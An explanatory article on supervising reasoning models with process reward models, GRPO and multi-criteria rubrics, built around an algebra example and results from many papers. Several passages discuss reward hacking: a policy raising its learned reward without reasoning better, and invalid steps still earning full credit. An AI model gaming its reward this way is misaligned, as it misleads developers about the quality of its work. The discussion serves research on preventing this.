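# Supervising the reasoning steps of AI models with several criteria

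## Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. Developers usually start with a general language model and use reinforcement learning to improve its problem solving. The model attempts many problems, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward text more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy and each complete attempt at a problem a rollout.

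An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. The alternative is to score the working as well, by dividing the rollout into steps and judging each one. A model that does this is called a process reward model (PRM). Most PRMs give each step a single number, but more recent methods judge a step on several named properties, or criteria. A written list of these criteria is called a rubric.

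The equation (x² − 9)/(x − 3) = 8, where x is not 3, shows why the working might matter. One rollout factors the numerator into (x − 3)(x + 3), cancels x − 3, and gets x + 3 = 8, so x = 5. A second does the same but then adds 3 instead of subtracting it, and gets x = 11. A third divides term by term, taking x²/x = x and −9/−3 = 3, and also gets x + 3 = 8 and x = 5. No rule of algebra permits that division. It happens to work for a difference of squares, but it fails on (x² + 9)/(x + 3), which is not x + 3. An outcome reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one gives the third rollout the same mark as the first.

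### From human labels to sampled ones

An early question in this research was whether such lucky solutions are common enough to matter. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model at DeepMind on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, among solutions with a right answer, how often at least one step was wrong. Final-answer error was similar for the two kinds of feedback, at 23.5% for training on answers alone and 22.3% for imitating human-written solutions. But the best model that learned from answers alone had a faulty step in 12.4% of its solutions with a right answer, compared with 3.8% for a model trained with a PRM.

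The size of that gap is uncertain because annotators checked 200 solutions per model and often disagreed. The figures are 2.1% and 0.5% if only errors marked by both raters count, and 22.8% and 7.1% if errors marked by either rater count. The order is the same either way. Surprisingly, a reward model trained only on final-answer labels agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the labels it was trained on. Training a policy against it reduced the share of flawed solutions to 5.5%, though Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect may be specific to GSM8K.

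Their PRM relied on human labels for only 1,560 solutions. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI introduced PRM800K, a dataset of 800,000 human judgements of single steps, each rated good, neutral or bad. The steps come from solutions to MATH, a set of competition problems much harder than GSM8K. They used the resulting PRM to pick the best of many sampled solutions and solved 78% of a representative subset of the test problems, significantly more than with outcome supervision. This is evidence only about choosing among finished solutions, because they did not train a policy on the step scores. The labels were also costly, yet about 20% of them are wrong according to *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

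In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) removed the need for annotators by defining a good step as one that can still lead to the right answer. A second model continues the solution from that step several times, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. Hard estimation counts the step as good if at least one continuation succeeds, while soft estimation uses the fraction that succeed. If three continuations out of eight end in x = 5, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.375. On 160 steps that they also labelled by hand, hard labels from four continuations were right 86% of the time. Some of the errors result from the definition itself, since a faulty step such as the term-by-term division can still lead to the right answer.

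Training with a reward after every step raised Mistral-7B's score from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. The same training with a learned outcome reward reached 81.8% and 31.3%, so more than half of the gain did not depend on rewarding individual steps.

### How GRPO turns rewards into training

Wang and colleagues trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward at each point in the text. *DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a variant that needs less computation because it drops this network and instead compares several rollouts on the same problem.

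For each problem the algorithm samples a group of G rollouts and obtains a reward for each, r₁ to r_G. It then subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, an operation called normalisation. The result is the advantage, the number that says how strongly training should make a piece of text more or less likely:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

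Suppose the group consists of the three solutions above and a fourth that factors the numerator wrongly. Two rewards are 1 and two are 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5.

| Rollout | Working | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Factors, cancels, subtracts 3 | 5 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Factors, cancels, adds 3 by mistake | 11 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | Divides term by term | 5 | 1 | +1 |
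| 4 | Factors x² − 9 as (x − 3)(x − 3) | 11 | 0 | −1 |

If only the first rollout had succeeded, the mean reward would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. That rollout's advantage would be about +1.73 and each of the others' about −0.58, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. If all four succeed or all four fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore uses a GRPO variant that keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong rollout.

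The last stage is the update of the policy. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For token t of rollout i, GRPO computes

$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

Here ρ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the rollout. The algorithm averages the expression above over the tokens of each rollout, then over the group and problems, and adjusts the policy to maximize the average. A positive advantage rewards raising ρ, and a negative one rewards lowering it. Clipping removes the incentive to move ρ far outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε in a single round, and a separate penalty discourages drift from a reference model.

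The most important feature of this formula for step supervision is that the advantage is indexed by rollout and not by token. Every token of rollout 2 receives −1, including those of the correct factoring, while the same factoring receives +1 in rollout 1. Deciding how much of the reward each part of a rollout should get is the problem of credit assignment, and outcome-only GRPO relies on averaging over many rollouts to solve it. Sound factoring appears more often in successful rollouts than in failed ones, so its average credit is positive. Averaging does not help against the term-by-term division, which succeeds on every problem of this form and so always receives +1.

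*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO with step rewards. A PRM scores every step in the group, and the algorithm normalises all these scores together. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it, so tokens in different steps can receive different advantages. In tests with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, this version did better than the outcome-only version on two benchmarks.

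### DeepSeek-R1 and the case against step scores

Less than a year later, DeepSeek built its best-known reasoning model without any of this. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first model, R1-Zero, whose reward came from fixed rules. A program compared the final answer with the known one or ran the model's code against test cases, and a second reward of equal weight covered the format of the response. R1-Zero was given no supervised examples of reasoning before the reinforcement learning. With 16 rollouts per question, its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The developers had tried PRMs early on and list them among their unsuccessful attempts. They give three reasons, but add that others might still make the method work.

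One difficulty with rewarding steps is that a fine-grained step is hard to define in general reasoning, and this seems to have changed little. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, report that most methods still split the text at line breaks or similar markers, which works tolerably well for algebra derivations but much less well for computer programs.

The developers also found it hard to determine whether an intermediate step is correct, since labels from models could be unsatisfactory and labels from people do not scale. This objection is now weaker, at least in mathematics. Zheng and colleagues collect results on ProcessBench, a test in which a model must find the earliest error in a solution. A 7-billion-parameter PRM of the *Math-Shepherd* type averages 31.5, the best later PRM in their comparison 76.0, and o1-mini, a general reasoning model acting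 as critic, 87.9. The number of labels required remains an obstacle. Solutions average 7.1 steps in ProcessBench and 13.4 in another such test, and each step needs its own label, whereas an outcome reward needs only one for the whole solution.

The remaining reason is reward hacking, in which the policy raises its measured reward without doing the task better. *DeepSeek-R1* calls this inevitable once a learned PRM supplies the reward, and retraining the PRM to keep up takes more computation. The final R1 model was also trained on a learned model of human preferences, but only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its second round of reinforcement learning, because longer exposure could lead to hacking. Later work mostly shares this concern. *VeriGate* (2026) credits PRMs with better credit assignment and faster learning but warns against relying on them as the main reward. *Program Learning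 with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) attributes the problem to PRMs predicting whether a step is right, when a program can check it.

Another argument, from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is that a model rewarded only for its answers can learn to notice and repair its own mistakes, and that step rewards would interfere with this. This is a conjecture about why R1 worked, but the way some steps are labelled gives it some basis. Uesato's annotators marked the first major mistake in a solution, and every step from there on counted as incorrect, so a later correction earned nothing. A different labelling rule can avoid this problem.

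PRMs remained in use after R1. Zheng and colleagues describe them as widely used to choose among finished solutions, to guide a search through partial ones, and to provide rewards in reinforcement learning, with applications from mathematics and code to web navigation, medicine and finance. They also rate PRMs as more expensive than outcome rewards and easier to exploit. The case for step scores is probably strongest where no program can check the answer, or where a right answer with bad reasoning is itself a failure. R1-Zero showed that a model can get far without step scores on tasks with a checkable answer.

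### One score or several criteria

Rewarding steps instead of answers leaves open what a step's score should measure. Uesato's PRM scored whether the solution was correct so far, while *Math-Shepherd* scored whether the right answer could still follow. The two scores can differ for the same step. For example, the term-by-term division is incorrect, but the right answer follows from it easily.

A rubric states such properties separately. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit natural-language criteria, each of which an evaluator can apply independently of the others. It calls a judgement holistic if it gives one overall verdict, analytic if it scores several dimensions separately, and atomic if it reduces each criterion to a yes-or-no question. PRM800K and *Math-Shepherd* are both holistic under this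 scheme, which treats the holistic class as a forerunner of rubrics proper.

A PRM can be trained on several criteria and still belong to the holistic class. The labelling instructions of *VersaPRM* (2025), a PRM for many subjects, call a step good only if it is correct, easy to verify, appropriate to the steps before it, and a reasonable direction to take. They also allow a good step to repair an earlier mistake. Each step gets a single label, which doesn't record why a bad step failed. Reasoning with retrieved documents adds a criterion that algebra doesn't need, which is whether the retrieved text supports the step. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a PRM to judge both this support and the step's logical validity, since a step can easily pass on one and fail on the other.

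A rubric for the term-by-term division might cover whether the arithmetic is right, whether the algebraic rule is valid, whether the step agrees with earlier ones, and whether it makes progress. A judge, meaning a language model that decides whether a criterion is met, should answer yes, no, yes, yes. A PRM might give 0.4 both to this step and to a valid step with an arithmetic slip, while the rubric distinguishes the two. But the rubric produces four values and the GRPO formula takes one reward, so anyone who trains on it must decide how to weigh the invalid rule against the three criteria the step meets.

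## What one score per step leaves out

A single step score can stand for at least four properties: the step is valid on its own, it agrees with the problem and the earlier steps, the solution needs it, and it raises the chance of a right answer. Most good steps have all four, so one number often works well enough.

A step can also meet some criteria and fail others when solving (x² − 9)/(x − 3) = 8, where x is not 3. Suppose a rollout reaches x + 3 = 8 and then multiplies both sides by x − 3. The new equation is true and contradicts nothing, but the solution doesn't need this step, which undoes the earlier cancelling. The step also makes success less likely, because it leads to x² − 8x + 15 = 0, which has the roots 3 and 5, and a careless solver will report both.

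| Step | Valid on its own | Agrees with the problem and earlier steps | Needed | Chance of reaching x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel x − 3 to get x + 3 = 8 | yes | yes | yes | rises |
| Multiply x + 3 = 8 by x − 3 | yes | yes | no | falls |
| Divide term by term to get x + 3 = 8 | no | yes | yes | rises |
| Solve x² − 8x + 15 = 0 and accept both roots | yes | no | yes | falls |

A single score has to rank the last three steps, and the right order depends on what the score is for. The term-by-term division is acceptable if only correct answers matter, but it is the first step to reject if the reasoning has to be sound.

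### Correctness and the chance of success

Most PRMs learn from labels for correctness, as in PRM800K, or for the chance of success, as in *Math-Shepherd*. A related label measures progress, which is the change in that chance from one step to the next. A redundant step that leaves the chance of success at 0.9 gets a label of 0.9 if the label is the chance itself, but 0 if it is the change.

This choice has a large effect on what a PRM learns. In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, Lee, Hong and Lee (2026) labelled the same 80,000 solutions in several ways, trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on each version, and tested the PRMs on PRMBench, a benchmark for finding faulty steps on which random guessing scores 50. The PRM trained on labels for the chance of success scored 38.8, and adding a progress term raised the score to 49.6. The PRM trained on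 their own label, which measures how far a step shifts a model's probabilities towards the right answer and away from wrong ones, scored 58.8. They had an interest in that last result, but the two existing methods also differ by more than ten points.

### Steps that later text repairs or spoils

A sampled label also depends on the model that finishes the solution. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* that a step's correctness should not depend on which model continues from it. They point out that a wrong step gets a good label if the model later corrects it. For example, a rollout that arrives at x = 11 may substitute 11 into the equation, get 14 instead of 8, and fix the mistake. They also describe the opposite error, where the model makes a mistake after a right step and the step gets a bad label.

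Hard estimation labels a step good if even one continuation succeeds, so it is especially likely to mislabel a wrong step when the model can repair the mistake later. If the model repairs a certain mistake 10% of the time, the wrong step has a 34% chance of being labeled good with four continuations (1 − 0.9⁴) and a 57% chance with eight. For such steps, more sampling makes a wrong label more likely. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that steps with a positive label but a very low success rate affect training like mislabeled steps.

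Xie and colleagues had seven models continue the solutions in PRM800K and compared the resulting hard labels with the human ones. The hard labels were between 61% and 67% accurate, far below the 86% that *Math-Shepherd* reported for its own sample. According to *SCAN* (2025), such noise comes mainly from the limits of the model that completes the solutions. Those limits can't depend only on size, because labels from a general 32-billion-parameter model were slightly less accurate than those from a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model.

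For repaired steps, Xie and colleagues have a judge read the successful continuations. A continuation that explicitly corrects the step counts as a failure for that step. This raised label accuracy from 61% to 71% with one of the models. Spoiled steps are harder to find, since a later failure is no evidence that an earlier step was wrong. For these, they train a PRM, replace the labels that differ strongly from its scores, and train again. The PRM's average score on ProcessBench, which tests finding the earliest error, rose from 30.4 with the original labels to 44.3 with the judge's corrections and 57.4 with both methods.

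The Hierarchical Reward Model (HRM) is designed to reward corrections. In *Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) train it on single steps and on pairs of consecutive steps merged into one. They label a pair good if its second step is good and bad otherwise, so a mistake followed by its correction is a good pair, and a sound step followed by a mistake is a bad one. Two neutral steps also make a bad pair, to discourage text that makes no progress. The method doesn't merge more than two steps because no simple rule covers the mixtures of labels in longer runs. The pairs are used only in training, and afterward HRM scores one step at a time like any other PRM.

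Wang, Jiang and colleagues had a 72-billion-parameter model propose several candidates for each step and used a reward model to choose among them. As the number of candidates grew from 2 to 24, accuracy fell from 70.0% to 57.7% with an ordinary PRM but rose from 72.2% to 80.0% with HRM. The accuracies are all multiples of 1/90, which suggests that the test had only about 90 problems. With automatically generated labels and 512 candidates, HRM led by only two to four problems for the two policies with results for both methods. Its lead was clearer on a 500-problem subset of MATH, where it scored 73.6% and the PRM scored 68.8%.

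It is also unclear how many repairs were in HRM's human-labelled training data. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *GPRM* that PRM800K cuts each solution off at its first wrong step. So most of the pairs that start badly and end well are probably a neutral step followed by a good one. HRM may therefore have learned more about accepting neutral steps than about recognising corrections.

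### Nine kinds of failure in PRMBench

ProcessBench tests whether a model can find an error but not which kinds of error it misses. To separate the kinds, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBench* by taking fully correct solutions from PRM800K and having GPT-4o rewrite them so that each contained one type of failure. The benchmark has 6,216 problems and 83,456 labelled steps. Volunteers checked a tenth of the problems and judged more than 92% of the changes correct.

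The nine categories fall into three groups. Simplicity covers unnecessary steps, soundness covers false ones, and sensitivity covers details such as missing conditions. The overall result, PRMScore, combines an F1 score for detecting wrong steps with one for recognising right steps. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For wrong steps, precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong steps that the model flags.

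The table gives the average for the 14 open PRMs that Song and colleagues tested, the result for GPRM-14B, and the performance of three human volunteers on a sample of 450 problems. GPRM-14B has the highest score in the November 2026 comparison by Zhang and colleagues.

| Group | Category | What the model should notice | 14 PRMs | GPRM-14B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Non-redundancy | A step the solution could do without | 50.5 | 69.5 | 80.2 |
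| Simplicity | Non-circular logic | A return to an earlier step | 52.9 | 64.8 | 81.7 |
| Soundness | Empirical soundness | A claim that contradicts established facts | 61.5 | 80.3 | 84.8 |
| Soundness | Step consistency | A contradiction between steps | 58.1 | 76.1 | 85.0 |
| Soundness | Domain consistency | A rule used where it does not hold | 56.3 | 75.4 | 81.3 |
| Soundness | Confidence invariance | A false claim made with great confidence | 64.2 | 82.6 | 86.1 |
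| Sensitivity | Prerequisite sensitivity | A missing condition or premise | 54.4 | 65.9 | 81.6 |
| Sensitivity | Deception resistance | A subtle change that still looks right | 59.5 | 75.2 | 82.1 |
| Sensitivity | Multi-solution consistency | That an alternative solution has no errors | 95.3 | 99.5 | 96.2 |
| | Overall | | 57.7 | 74.6 | 83.8 |

GPRM-14B comes within nine points of the volunteers in every soundness category. The largest gaps are 17 points for circular logic, 16 for missing conditions and 11 for redundancy. A step can have any of these flaws even when every sentence in it is true. For example, multiplying both sides of x + 3 = 8 by x − 3 is circular, but a PRM that mainly checks for false statements can miss it.

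Newer general models may do better than these figures suggest, since those Song and colleagues tested are from early 2025 or earlier. On *MedPRMBench* (2026), a medical counterpart with the same kind of score, GPT-5.4 reached 75.4 and a specialised medical PRM reached 56.1.

The near-perfect scores for multi-solution consistency are weak evidence of good judgment, because a model that accepts every step would also do well there. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) report in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a widely used PRM, accepts 95% of the correct steps in PRMBench but catches only 31% of the wrong ones. They trace this partly to the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct, although only 14.2% of the solutions are correct throughout.

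Accepting wrong steps also does more lasting damage than rejecting right ones. Suppose a judge picks one solution from many, of which a share p are right, and it passes all the right ones but also a share α of the wrong ones. Agrawal and colleagues prove that accuracy approaches p/(p + (1 − p)α) as the policy samples more solutions. If half of the solutions are right and the judge passes half of the wrong ones, the limit is 67%. A judge whose only mistake is rejecting some right solutions has no such limit and just needs more samples.

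Their remedy also considers whether a step comes at the right time. They take a later step from the same solution and present it to the PRM as a wrong continuation of an earlier part. For example, a step might give the root of a quadratic before simplifying it. The root may be correct, but nothing has yet established it. This expanded their training set from about 26,000 pairs to 220,000 without new human labels. The full method reduced the share of wrong steps that the PRM accepts from 69.3% to 47.1%.

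A PRM that is poor at finding errors can still be good at choosing answers. Song and colleagues also had seven PRMs each pick the best of eight solutions, and found almost no correlation between accuracy on this task and PRMScore (−0.05, where 1 would be perfect agreement). *Math-Shepherd*'s PRM had the lowest PRMScore of the seven (47.0), but picked a right answer more often than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (74.3% vs. 73.4%). All seven accuracies were within 2.4 points of each other, so their ranking means little. Still, one would expect a PRM whose labels measure the chance of success to be better at choosing answers than at finding errors.

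### PathFinder-PRM

If errors differ in kind, a PRM might do better by naming the kind before it gives a score. Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, tested this with PathFinder-PRM, which has 7 billion parameters. Each step in its training data has three labels, all 0 or 1:

- The math label is 1 if the step has no mistake in calculation, algebra or the use of a formula.
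- The consistency label is 1 if the step agrees with the problem, the earlier steps and any established constraints.
- The correctness label is 1 if the step is free of errors and is also a good way to continue.

Most of the data comes from PRM800K. A step that the human annotators rated good is labeled (1, 1, 1). A neutral step is labeled (1, 1, 0), on the assumption that it contains no error but does not help much. A bad rating does not specify the error, so Pala and colleagues use a 32-billion-parameter language model to assign the three labels and discard the step if the model finds no fault. In the running example, multiplying by x − 3 would be labeled (1, 1, 0), the term-by-term division (0, 1, 0), and accepting both roots (1, 0, 0).

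About 345,000 of the 400,000 training samples come from PRM800K. The rest have sampled labels, and the same language model filters them. A step with a positive sampled label stays only if the model gives it (1, 1, 1), and a step with a negative sampled label stays only if the model gives it at least one 0.

PathFinder-PRM then processes each step twice. Let Q be the problem, s_t the current step and s_{<t} the steps before it:

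$$M_t, C_t = f(Q, s_{<t}, s_t), \qquad R_t = f(Q, s_{<t}, s_t, M_t, C_t)$$

In the first pass, PathFinder-PRM fills in two blanks at the same time, the math label M and the consistency label C, so that neither answer can influence the other. The second pass adds these labels to the input and leaves a blank for correctness. The reward R is the probability of a positive label in that blank. The model therefore still produces one reward per step and uses the error types only as intermediate results.

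Pala and colleagues also trained two simpler versions. One keeps both passes but predicts a single error label in the first, and the other uses one pass and predicts only correctness. In the table, guided search means the PRM chooses among eight candidates for each step, and the number reported is the average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Version | PRMBench | ProcessBench | Guided search |
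|---|---|---|---|
| Two error types, then reward | 67.7 | 69.5 | 48.3 |
| One error label, then reward | 67.3 | 67.0 | 45.4 |
| Reward only | 64.9 | 67.6 | 45.5 |

On PRMBench, nearly all of the improvement comes from looking for errors before giving a reward. Splitting the errors into two types adds only 0.4 points, close to the 0.3-point change when Pala and colleagues added another 150,000 automatically labelled samples. The split adds 2.5 and 2.9 points on the other two tests, but almost all of the gain in guided search comes from solving about six more problems in two small competition sets, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. On the larger MATH benchmark, the version with one error label scored higher, at 80.4% against 78.8%.

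The error types may also make the model worse at detecting redundant steps. The version without them scored 57.9 on redundancy, compared with 52.1 for the full model, even though the full model scored about five points higher on soundness. Neither first-pass question is about whether the step is needed, so a redundant step reaches the second pass with two clean labels, which might make the model more likely to accept it.

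GPRM gives stronger support for using several criteria. It writes an analysis of each step under four headings (agreement with earlier steps, use by later steps, validity in itself, and relevance to the problem) and then gives one verdict. When Zhang and colleagues removed the validity check from a 4-billion-parameter version, its score fell by 4.2 points on PRMBench and 9.4 on ProcessBench. Removing only the relevance check lowered the scores by 3.0 and 7.6. Merging PathFinder-PRM's error types still leaves a label for whether there is an error, whereas removing a heading from GPRM removes a whole criterion. Together, the two experiments suggest that a new criterion is worth adding if it covers something the others miss, and that dividing an existing criterion more finely helps much less.

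### Separate rewards for separate spans

PathFinder-PRM and GPRM both apply all their criteria to the same unit, the step, but some criteria fit a different unit better. Completeness, for example, can only be judged over a whole answer. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) built an early system on this idea in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, for long answers to factual questions instead of mathematics. They trained three reward models on human annotations. One checks each part of a sentence for irrelevance, repetition and incoherence, another checks each sentence for factual errors, and the last scores the completeness of the whole answer. They chose the first two units partly because annotators rarely agreed on the exact boundaries of an error but agreed fairly well on whether a sentence contained one.

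Each reward goes to the last token of the span it concerns. If T_j^k is the last token of the j-th span for reward model k, the reward at token t is

$$r_t = \sum_{k}\sum_{j} \mathbf{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x, y, j)$$

where x is the question, y is the answer and w_k is the weight of that reward model. The method, which its developers call Fine-Grained RLHF, also subtracts the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model, and trains with PPO.

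Wu and colleagues compared Fine-Grained RLHF, which used three rewards, with a single reward model trained on people's overall preferences between answers. Their own reward models scored 81.6% of sentences as free of factual errors with the three rewards and 78.1% with the single one. Only the single reward made answers less relevant than before training. Human raters preferred the Fine-Grained RLHF answers in 30.5% of cases and the single-reward answers in 24.5%, and rated the rest as ties. The three rewards may have done better partly because narrow judgements are easier to learn. The completeness model agreed with the human ranking of two answers 70.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% for the overall preference model.

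The three rewards also conflicted. Doubling the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4 shortened the answers by about a third and reduced the share of sentences without factual errors from 86.0% to 76.0%. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward, the policy copied long passages from its source texts, and its completeness score nearly tripled.

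## Writing the criteria and judging by them

Fine-Grained RLHF needs human annotations and a separately trained reward model for every criterion. Adding a criterion to a rubric takes only a sentence, because a general language model can act as the judge. The hard part is finding criteria that separate good solutions from bad ones and getting the judge to apply them correctly.

### Rubrics as Rewards

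Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, developed a method called RaR for medical and scientific questions, many of which have no answer that a program can check. For each of about 40,000 questions, they gave a language model the question and a reference answer and asked for 7 to 20 criteria. The resulting rubrics average 7.5. The model also labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a mistake to avoid), and these labels correspond to weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A judge then answers yes or no for each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that the response meets:

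$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the response meets it and 0 otherwise. In one example, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient in the first four hours. The rubric has two essential criteria (applying the right formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, so the weights add up to 5.3. A response that gets only the recommended dose wrong scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81.

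In another version of RaR, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the response one rating from 1 to 10. This did better overall than the weighted sum when Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO. They tested the rating version on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that come with criteria written by physicians:

| Basis of the judge's rating | HealthBench score |
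|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

A rubric and a reference answer each add about eight points, and a rubric based on a reference answer adds twelve. The exact weights seem to matter little. In a separate comparison, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, but keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

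Both versions of RaR reduce the rubric to one number for the whole response. A reward of 0.81 doesn't show which criterion failed or which sentence caused the failure, so GRPO gives the correct calculation the same credit or blame as the wrong dose.

### Factual and process criteria

Reference answers often state a result without the reasoning behind it. In *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore have OpenAI's o3 model write a full solution to each problem and discard it if the final answer is wrong. From the remaining solutions, o3 derives factual criteria, which cover intermediate and final results, and process criteria, which cover essential steps and valid logic. A response that meets all the factual criteria gets a reward of 1, whatever its reasoning. Otherwise, the reward is the weighted share of all criteria it meets, as in RaR.

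This rule is meant to protect correct solutions that differ from o3's, but it protects only those that reach the same intermediate results. For the equation (x² − 9)/(x − 3) = 8, the factual criteria might be x + 3 = 8 and x = 5, and a process criterion might require cancelling the common factor. A student could instead multiply out, get x² − 8x + 15 = 0, and reject the root 3. This solution is valid, but it loses credit twice because it never produces x + 3 = 8 and doesn't cancel the factor. The invalid term-by-term division produces both results and gets full marks.

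The full method, RGR-GRPO, also uses the rubric to improve one rollout. If none of the first seven rollouts meets every criterion, the policy is shown the criteria that the best one failed and rewrites it to produce the eighth. Bi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model and averaged its accuracy over 12 benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge. Accuracy was 52.3% with the outcome reward, 53.7% with the rubric reward alone, and 55.8% with the full method. The process criteria contributed little to these gains, since with only factual criteria the rubric reward alone still reached 53.5% and the full method 55.2%. But the benchmarks score final answers, so they could miss an improvement in the reasoning.

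### Steps that correct solutions share

AutoRubric (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), also known as AutoRubric-R1V, derives criteria from the policy's own correct solutions, so it doesn't need a stronger model's solution or a written reference solution. The paper applies the method to problems with images, such as geometry questions with a diagram. A briefly trained version of the policy attempts each problem eight times. If more than three attempts reach the known answer, a language model compares the successful ones and turns the steps they share into criteria. The idea is that a step found in many correct solutions is probably necessary, while an error or detour is likely to appear in only a few.

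This produced rubrics for 67% of about 39,000 problems, averaging 3.47 criteria each. The problems without rubrics are mostly those the policy rarely solves. During training, the reward is a weighted average of the outcome reward and the share of criteria met.

Jia and colleagues measured ordinary accuracy and a strict accuracy that also requires the stated answer to match the conclusion of the reasoning.

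| Reward | Accuracy | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| Outcome and a judge without a rubric | 53.1% | 49.4% |
| Outcome and a judge with a rubric | 55.3% | 53.2% |

The rubric reward raised accuracy by 1.5 points and strict accuracy by 6.2, so most of the benefit is in consistency. But strict accuracy doesn't test whether the reasoning is valid, so a solution that divides term by term and then answers 5 would pass.

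A correct but unusual solution can lose credit under AutoRubric because it lacks the common steps. The judge is instructed to accept equivalent formulas but to require any calculation in the rubric to appear explicitly, so doing one mentally also loses credit. The rubric could also reward an incorrect step, such as term-by-term division, if most successful attempts used it. The prompt for writing rubrics includes an instruction to exclude incorrect calculations even if they recur, but the model has to recognise them first.

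### Lists of observed errors

A rubric can also list mistakes to look for. Sanders, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, give a language model several hundred failed attempts from one field together with the correct solutions, and ask what went wrong. The result is a list of about 250 errors, each with a short description, a keyword and instructions for recognising it. To judge a new solution, a model picks the relevant keywords and checks only the errors filed under them, and the solution counts as wrong if the model finds even one.

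With the list, Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge caught 61% of wrong mathematics solutions, up from 16% without it. But balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on right and wrong solutions, rose only from 53.8% to 58.6%. Guessing would give 50%. These figures imply that the judge accepted about 92% of correct solutions without the list and only about 56% with it.

A long list makes such false alarms likely because one mistaken match is enough to reject a solution. If a judge checks for 30 errors and has an independent 2% chance of wrongly matching each one, it will reject 45% of correct solutions. Solutions that explore a wrong idea and then abandon it are especially likely to be wrongly rejected. For this reason, Sanders and colleagues first had a model summarise each solution, keeping only the steps that affected the answer.

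The error list was still useful for training. A 4-billion-parameter model solved 5.5% of a set of mathematics problems before reinforcement learning, 10.5% after training with a plain judge, and 15.2% after training with a judge that had the list. Training with an outcome reward, which uses known answers, gave 16.1%, or about three more problems out of 340 than the judge with the list. The list required 200 failed attempts checked against known answers, while the outcome reward required 1,400 training problems with answers.

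### Overlapping and uninformative criteria

None of these methods guarantees that each criterion measures something different. In the bicarbonate rubric, one criterion requires the right formula and another requires the calculation that follows from it. A response with the wrong factor in the formula fails both and scores 0.68, lower than the 0.81 scored by a response that recommends the wrong dose.

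In GRPO, this kind of overlap can even remove the penalty for a different fault. Suppose a judge scores the four earlier solutions to (x² − 9)/(x − 3) = 8 on three equally weighted criteria. The first is whether the solution simplifies the fraction validly, and the second is whether it solves the simplified equation correctly. The third criterion is whether the answer satisfies the simplified equation, which repeats the second in different words.

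| Rollout | Fault | Simplifies validly | Solves correctly | Answer satisfies simplified equation | Advantage, first two criteria | Advantage, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1.73 | +1.41 |
| 2 | Adds 3 instead of subtracting | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 | −1.41 |
| 3 | Divides term by term | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.58 | 0 |
| 4 | Factors wrongly | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.58 | 0 |

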